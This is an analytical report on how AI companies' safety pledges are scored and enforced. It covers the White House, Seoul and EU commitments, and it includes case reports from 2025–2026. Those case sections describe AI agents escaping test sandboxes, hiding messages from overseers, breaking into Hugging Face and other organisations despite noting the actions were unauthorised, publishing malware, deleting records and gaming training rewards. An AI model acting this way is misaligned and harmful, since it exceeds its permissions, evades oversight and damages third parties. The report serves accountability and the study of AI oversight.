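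A company earned a point if a document it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the passage asks. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all the authors discussed the rest.

The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%, and Apple last with 4 points, or 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic's 24 points, or 80%, show how a total comes about:

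| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | 3 of 3 | It described tests by its staff and by outside biosecurity experts |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and gave new models to the US AI Safety Institute |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | Its policy mentions an insider-risk programme, but not a specific limit on who can reach the weights |
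| Reporting by outsiders | 2 of 2 | It pays people who find flaws in its models |
| Watermarking of audio and images | 4 of 4 | It makes no such models, so it got the points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | It published its models' abilities, limits and test results |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | Points for safety research and child protection, none for privacy or for empowering its trust and safety team |
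| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses on using Claude were not aimed at students or workers in general |

Four of these points are for watermarks that Anthropic had no reason to make. It earned another by reporting child abuse material to a national clearing house, which US law already requires of online services. It lost a point on securing model weights because its policy describes tools for managing access without mentioning the weights, though Anthropic may well have restricted access to them anyway.

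Commitments with more indicators also count for more in the result. Public reporting has seven indicators and reporting by outsiders has two, so describing a model counts for more than three times as much as paying people to find its flaws. If each commitment had the same weight, the average for all companies would be 49%. If the watermarking points were left out, it would be 47%.

Companies scored lowest on weight security, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero, according to the paper's summary. But the paper's score table gives one of those eleven, Palantir, all three points, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Either way, most signers had published nothing that showed how they protected their weights.

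The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's result supports this. It was the only July signer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers were the Forum's six members and took the top six places. Something these six share, such as money or large safety teams, probably matters more than when they signed. Forum membership itself could earn a company two points, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

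### What a zero can mean

A company could score zero because it did nothing, published nothing about what it did, or published documents that were too vague. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish. Companies also have good reason not to publish details of how they secure model weights, since those details could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises publicly, with the stated aim, among others, of earning public trust. They add that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose as much without endangering their models. This is a good answer to companies that call disclosure impossible, but a company that scored zero may still protect its weights well.

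Some companies may have scored zero on a commitment only because it was a poor fit for them. The researchers acknowledge that several signers hardly developed models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. These companies still got no points for weight security, while companies without audio or image models got full points for watermarking. The first rule lowers scores and the second raises them, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

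Vague promises cause a different problem, because the scorers have to decide what counts as keeping them, and a different decision could change the score a lot. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection got the one for empowering trust and safety teams. The ambiguous wording was a main reason the two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the scores.

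Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had worked, because nobody had scored the companies on the same indicators in early 2023, before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed. Some of the practices that earn points, such as paying outsiders to find security flaws, also make commercial sense without a pledge.

The researchers make three recommendations. First, commitments should define exactly what a company has to achieve and what evidence would prove it. Second, commitments should suit the company's role, as in a 2024 pledge on sexual images that gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks. Third, companies should report publicly on what they have done, including what they changed because of the pledge, for instance six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions. The 2026 Accord meets part of the first recommendation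 because its tasks now have dates, but its published terms do not require a public report.

One of the authors, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the EU code, which the paper describes as unrelated.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies repeatedly and more broadly than the study of the White House commitments, which covers one pledge at one date. Its fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

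These experts also saw press reports, court cases and safety benchmark results, so the index covers some conduct as well as disclosure. For example, xAI received a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, both of which bear directly on biological risk. Some outside testers, including testers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, received money from the developer.

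In the first edition (2024), Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. The leaders' grades have therefore risen somewhat. But between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July edition as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The best evidence is that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development, which anyone can check by comparing the documents. The changes in grades are weaker evidence because the July edition had two new indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI failed to return the questionnaire for the first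 time since the first edition.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Chinese companies are also difficult to score. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that publishing one's own rules is much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. The 2026 reviewers received a guide to Chinese regulation, but the institute still faulted Chinese companies for not publishing a framework.

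The index may have led companies to disclose more. Five companies also answered the questionnaire for the December 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025, and a year later Anthropic had too. But OpenAI published its policy after press reports about restrictive clauses in it, so press coverage may have prompted more of this disclosure than the index did.

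The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral scorer. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015, but the institute still gave his company xAI a failing grade. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. These two indicators can affect only one of the six areas scored, but a company can lose credit in that area simply for disagreeing with the institute.

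### Scores for the frameworks promised at Seoul

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) came closest to scoring the Seoul commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the French non-profit SaferAI. They scored twelve of the safety frameworks that companies published after the summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. A company that "may consider" a pause scored lower than one that promised to pause.

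Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median score was 18%.

The Seoul commitments require much less than a nuclear regulator would, so a company that scores 18% has not necessarily broken 82% of its promises. METR, which only checked whether an element was present, found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and her co-authors looked for particular arrangements and gave seven of the twelve a zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company could therefore keep a promise to explain who is responsible while leaving out most of the checks that are normal in other dangerous industries.

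The different scorers rank the companies in roughly the same order, but their scores are far apart:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
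| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |

The scorers read many of the same documents, so their similar rankings are less reassuring than they seem. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, although the index's own experts assign the grades. If a company's documents are misleading, every scorer could make the same mistake.

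The scores for Google and Meta depend heavily on which evidence is counted. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework, because it describes threats in more detail and uses fewer phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google is well ahead on the index, which also counts research and testing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company could score well for having a biological threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it.

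### Whether the European code raised the standard

The same method can help show whether a code asks for anything new. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford report, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from over a dozen companies for passages matching the safety and security measures in the EU code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not judge whether any company complied.

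Much of the draft therefore had precedents in the industry, at least on paper. The framework that the final code requires as its central document also resembles the safety policies companies already had, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out.

The precedents appear to have been weakest in two areas, judging by the framework scores. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk, and below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The final code sets requirements for both. It also generally requires independent outside evaluation, which was still very rare in the 2026 index.

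A code can also raise the standard even if every measure in it has a precedent. A company that copied the best published practice on each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%. A code that made each company adopt the others' best practices would therefore require all of them to do much more. It would also make those practices harder to abandon, which matters if companies have been weakening their own promises.

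OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes the code as building on work the company had already done. As evidence, it lists testing before release, published reports on its models, outside testers and a safety framework dating from 2023. It does not go through the code's measures one by one, so a reader cannot tell which ones required OpenAI to change its practices.

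The index also reports that OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", a detail that OpenAI's article leaves out. The two accounts can both be true, because internal use is not the same as release. But someone who read only the article might think that outsiders had tested the model before anyone relied on it.

OpenAI seems to have changed at least one part of its documents. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework was the only one to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looked for. OpenAI's lacked harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's compulsory risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, and it included manipulation. Meta, which refused to sign the code, still left manipulation out of its evaluations, according to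 the Future of Life Institute.

Two companies are too few to prove much, and writing about a risk is easier than testing for it. But this is what one would expect if the code had widened the range of risks its signatories consider.

### Signing, compliance, changed conduct and harm

Scoring studies are less useful for checking who has signed a code than for the other three tests of its performance, because anyone can read the list of signers. But they do show that a signature may mean little. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, yet it had published no safety framework and came last in the July 2026 index, even though the index gives companies some credit for signing.

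Scorers can judge whether a company kept a promise to publish something. By this measure, six Seoul signers broke their promise to publish a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Published documents are not enough to judge promises about what happens inside a company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and proposes that outsiders check.

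The EU code could make scoring harder for people outside government, because most of what its signatories must write goes only to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, may have sent the Office a framework that no scorer has seen. Regulators will know much more than before, but public scores may become a less reliable guide to compliance.

The best evidence that companies changed their conduct is the growth in the number of safety frameworks. Only four companies had one in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Twelve did by December 2025, and several of them had published theirs close to the February 2025 deadline agreed at Seoul. California had not yet passed its law at that point, so the Seoul pledge probably explains some of the increase, although companies could also anticipate the EU code.

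Comparing signatories with non-signatories is less helpful. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the pledge and published no framework, but the Chinese companies that signed published none either. A company's home country may therefore explain whether it publishes a framework as well as its signature does. The low scores also suggest that the pledge did more to get companies to write frameworks than to make those frameworks strict.

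Only the index grades companies on harm, and its harm grades do not always match the quality of a company's documents. Meta has a published framework and got a C- for it, but a D- for current harms. Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no framework, but each got a C- for current harms. Meta's products have far more users in the countries whose courts and newspapers supplied much of the evidence, so its low grade may partly reflect how much of the harm became public.

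## Case reports of AI commitments under pressure

Case reports describe what companies did when they had something to lose. This makes them better suited to judging whether a company will follow its safety framework when that means delaying a product or stopping an expensive training run, which scoring the framework can't show. The best-documented cases for frontier AI involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In some, the company held back a model or stopped training even though no code clearly required it to.

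### A safety report that came after the model

In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to give the results of safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but the promise set no deadline for publication.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April, it published a six-page summary with few details about dangerous capabilities. Google later reported that the model had reached the early-warning level for one of the company's cyberattack thresholds, but not the threshold itself.

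In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of public transparency. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline and did not define a release, so neither side could prove its case. OpenAI had relied on a similar ambiguity in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model was not a frontier model.

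The EU code, which appeared three months later, is much clearer about timing, since signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. But it would not have helped Google's users much, because the public may see only a summary. The Office can also allow a delay of 15 business days, one less than Google took to publish its summary.

### How two companies rewrote their frameworks

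A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Under OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The second version, from April 2025, dropped these scores and allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capabilities if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The old score also depended on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards, so the change is smaller than it seems.

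Two other changes in that version loosened the framework more clearly. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, and it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In the earlier delegation example, a company's bias grew when its rivals cut their safeguards, and this clause makes that effect part of OpenAI's policy. However, the new version also required written reports on safeguards as well as capabilities, and added research into models that hide their abilities.

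The EU code probably helped bring the subject of manipulation back into OpenAI's documents in May 2026, since OpenAI had dropped it when only its own policy applied.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. In May 2025 it narrowed one of those procedures, its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change.

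The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports, some reviewed by outsiders, and a list of public goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the goals as a way to "chart a course in public" on security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Missing a goal does not break a commitment, so the new policy constrains Anthropic's conduct less than the old one, but it requires the company to tell outsiders more. Some of the evidence against Anthropic later in 2026 came from the risk reports.

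The three companies' frameworks remain similarly vague on outside testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". A company could release a model without any outside test and still comply with such wording.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". OpenAI's framework covers major agents that only its own staff use, but requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest level, "Critical". It was therefore unclear how much protection OpenAI had promised for a research model it never meant to release.

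OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for each other, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after some repairs.

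OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one test. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped the test environment and looked for the answers elsewhere. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

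Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion "a significant security incident", and OpenAI described the test site as tightly controlled, according to DW. Five weeks later, the public learned that agents had been getting round the controls since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

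OpenAI concluded that it had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. When it later repeated the hacking test, using the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. If they are roughly right, the company already had effective safeguards but used them mainly on released models, where its promises were clearest.

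Besides its six-day investigation of the incident with Redwood Research, METR tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and reported in October that the system had gaps.

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Both companies had promised the White House "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", and Anthropic was doing this red-teaming, as promised, when its models attacked real companies.

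Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

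Anthropic published an account of the incidents a week after starting its search. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the research model's episode, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned, and added a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August among transcripts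 that its first search had missed. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

To its credit, Anthropic corrected itself within two months, but readers in August had little to check its first account against and could not have known it was too favourable. Casar, a US congressman, complained that nobody could test Anthropic's assurance about its normal safeguards while it withheld the logs. The UK's AI Security Institute provided some independent evidence on 4 August, when it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, which gave the model internet access by design. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with permission to see confidential information.

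All these incidents happened during the kind of testing that the codes ask companies to do. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the EU code requires signatories to give them a version with as few safeguards as possible. That makes it more important to contain the test. A month after its disclosure, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its less protected models to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them, including sealing the test environment, confirming that each task has a solution, stating which targets are off limits and monitoring runs as they happen. These practices are in effect a small code of practice, and Anthropic wrote that it was also following them internally.

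### Pauses and a restricted release

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Some of this work resumed after two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wrote that the delays had a significant cost. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had again gained limited internet access.

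OpenAI's August account mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. Its own framework may have influenced its response, because OpenAI thought its coming Astra models might have "cyber-critical" capabilities, a level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. Public pressure was also strong. The break-in was in the news, over a thousand employees of AI companies had just signed a statement about competitive pressure, and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI also had a more direct reason to act, since the agents had taken over part of its own research systems. Similarly, chemical companies in Responsible Care seem to have done more about accidents, which hurt them directly, than about pollution.

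The September pause is slightly better evidence that OpenAI had changed how it worked, because a much smaller event prompted it. Before the Hugging Face case became public, OpenAI had also paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Anthropic's main act of restraint was to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Only selected organisations could use the model, and they were to use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic cited the risk that others would misuse the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them.

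Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability, so it probably did not require the restriction. The EU code, which Anthropic had signed, requires companies to address the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, but the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties behind it. Anthropic most likely restricted the model on its own judgement, perhaps encouraged by the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell. Nine weeks later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

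Unauthorised users reportedly got into the restricted Mythos Preview model through a supplier on the day Anthropic announced it, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which cites Bloomberg. Withholding a model from sale reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the size of that reduction depends on the security of everyone who still has access.

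### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Anthropic's policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in this version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

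The public sentence was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have taken it to mean the company was safely below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

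METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

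Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, much of which METR itself called ambiguous.

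The terms of access vary a lot, even between reviews of the same document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A reviewer in that position can find weak arguments but will probably miss facts that the company left out or did not know.

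Five days after METR published its findings on acceleration, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations about future models rather than its observations of current ones. METR's review may have sped up the decision, but the filing does not show whether it did.

### How such cases come to light

Failures are much more likely to become public than quiet compliance. Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026, after the model began to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It described both decisions only in August, while explaining what had gone wrong elsewhere. Other companies may have made similar decisions without mentioning them. Anthropic's decisions also partly served its commercial interest, because a model that cheats in training is a worse product.

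Candid companies also supply more of the evidence against themselves, so a developer that never searched its records would appear to have a cleaner history. Anthropic's August report revealed that conversations with contractors had run without its filters for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company therefore raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for revealing alarming facts when it did not have to.

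Most of these cases involve three companies, so they are a poor guide to how often commitments fail across the industry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made the same point about the summer incidents, writing that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". A case report can show that a particular promise did not prevent a particular failure, and sometimes why, but it cannot show what the company would have done without a commitment.

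### Which promises covered training and internal use

| Commitment | Training and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Protect unreleased model weights | Test beforehand; publish a report |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Assess risks "as appropriate"; stop development in extreme cases | Assess risks; hold back a model above the company's own threshold |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Covers major internal agents; safeguards during development only at "Critical" | Safeguards from "High" upwards |
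| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Regular risk reports that also discuss internal use | Safeguards that depend on the model's capabilities |
| EU code (2025) | Covers both, but the full assessment is due only by release | Full assessment, outside tests and a Model Report |

Companies' firmest promises concern the release of models, but the most serious failures of 2026 happened earlier, in training and testing. The promises focus on release partly because, when companies made the first ones in 2023, an unreleased model seemed to endanger few people unless it was stolen. By 2026 an unreleased model could break into another company's systems by itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports questions about whether even the EU's AI Act, which is binding, covers models that escape from a test.

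Outside scrutiny has begun to reach the earlier stages as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and the Accord's controls are meant to apply during training. Companies adopted these measures voluntarily and can change them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already changed their frameworks.

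## The first enforcement of codes backed by law

OpenAI and Anthropic could loosen their own frameworks because no law stopped them. In 2026, legislation began to give companies' promises some legal backing. California's statute on safety frameworks took effect in January, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the legal duties underlying the EU code.

### What the Commission can do

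*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's four main powers article by article. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a company's safety documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

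Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it ask for access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can demand all the access the company's own staff have, and more. The company may also have to switch off any logging that would show it what the testers did. This is far more access than METR or other outside reviewers got in 2026. When the Commission chooses experts, it considers whether they had a contract with any AI provider in the previous twelve months. Many of the most skilled evaluators have had such contracts, so applying this criterion strictly could leave few candidates.

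*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require mitigations if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

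Finally, the Commission can fine a company that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

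To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company infringed the Act, mishandled an information request, ignored an order or refused access to its model. Breaking the code is not enough on its own. The code still guides how the Commission supervises signatories and can affect the size of a fine, although Article 101 does not specify whether a company's commitments count for or against it. A signatory that had kept most of its commitments could ask for a lower fine, while one that had promised to use outside evaluators and used none would struggle to argue that it did not know what a careful developer does.

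### From the first letters to planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, but that can't be right, because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed them at a midday briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

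Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Mills writes that more than 30 companies got questions on safety, security and copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reported that more than 30 got questions about copyright and only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. Mätzler's account fits Euractiv's better, since he writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Probably far fewer than 30 companies, then, had to explain their safety measures.

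The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models physically and against hackers, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- **Monitoring:** how the company watches what people do with a model after its release

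The Commission can ask about outside evaluators, even though only the code requires them, because it can request any information it needs to judge compliance. A company that has not signed the code could reasonably take the question as a hint that it should use them.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. OpenAI had by then filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,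 was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but Cornelißen does not describe this as an evaluation under Article 92.

Virkkunen said in August that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's break-ins, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

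In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. Meanwhile, several non-profits, including CeSIA, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

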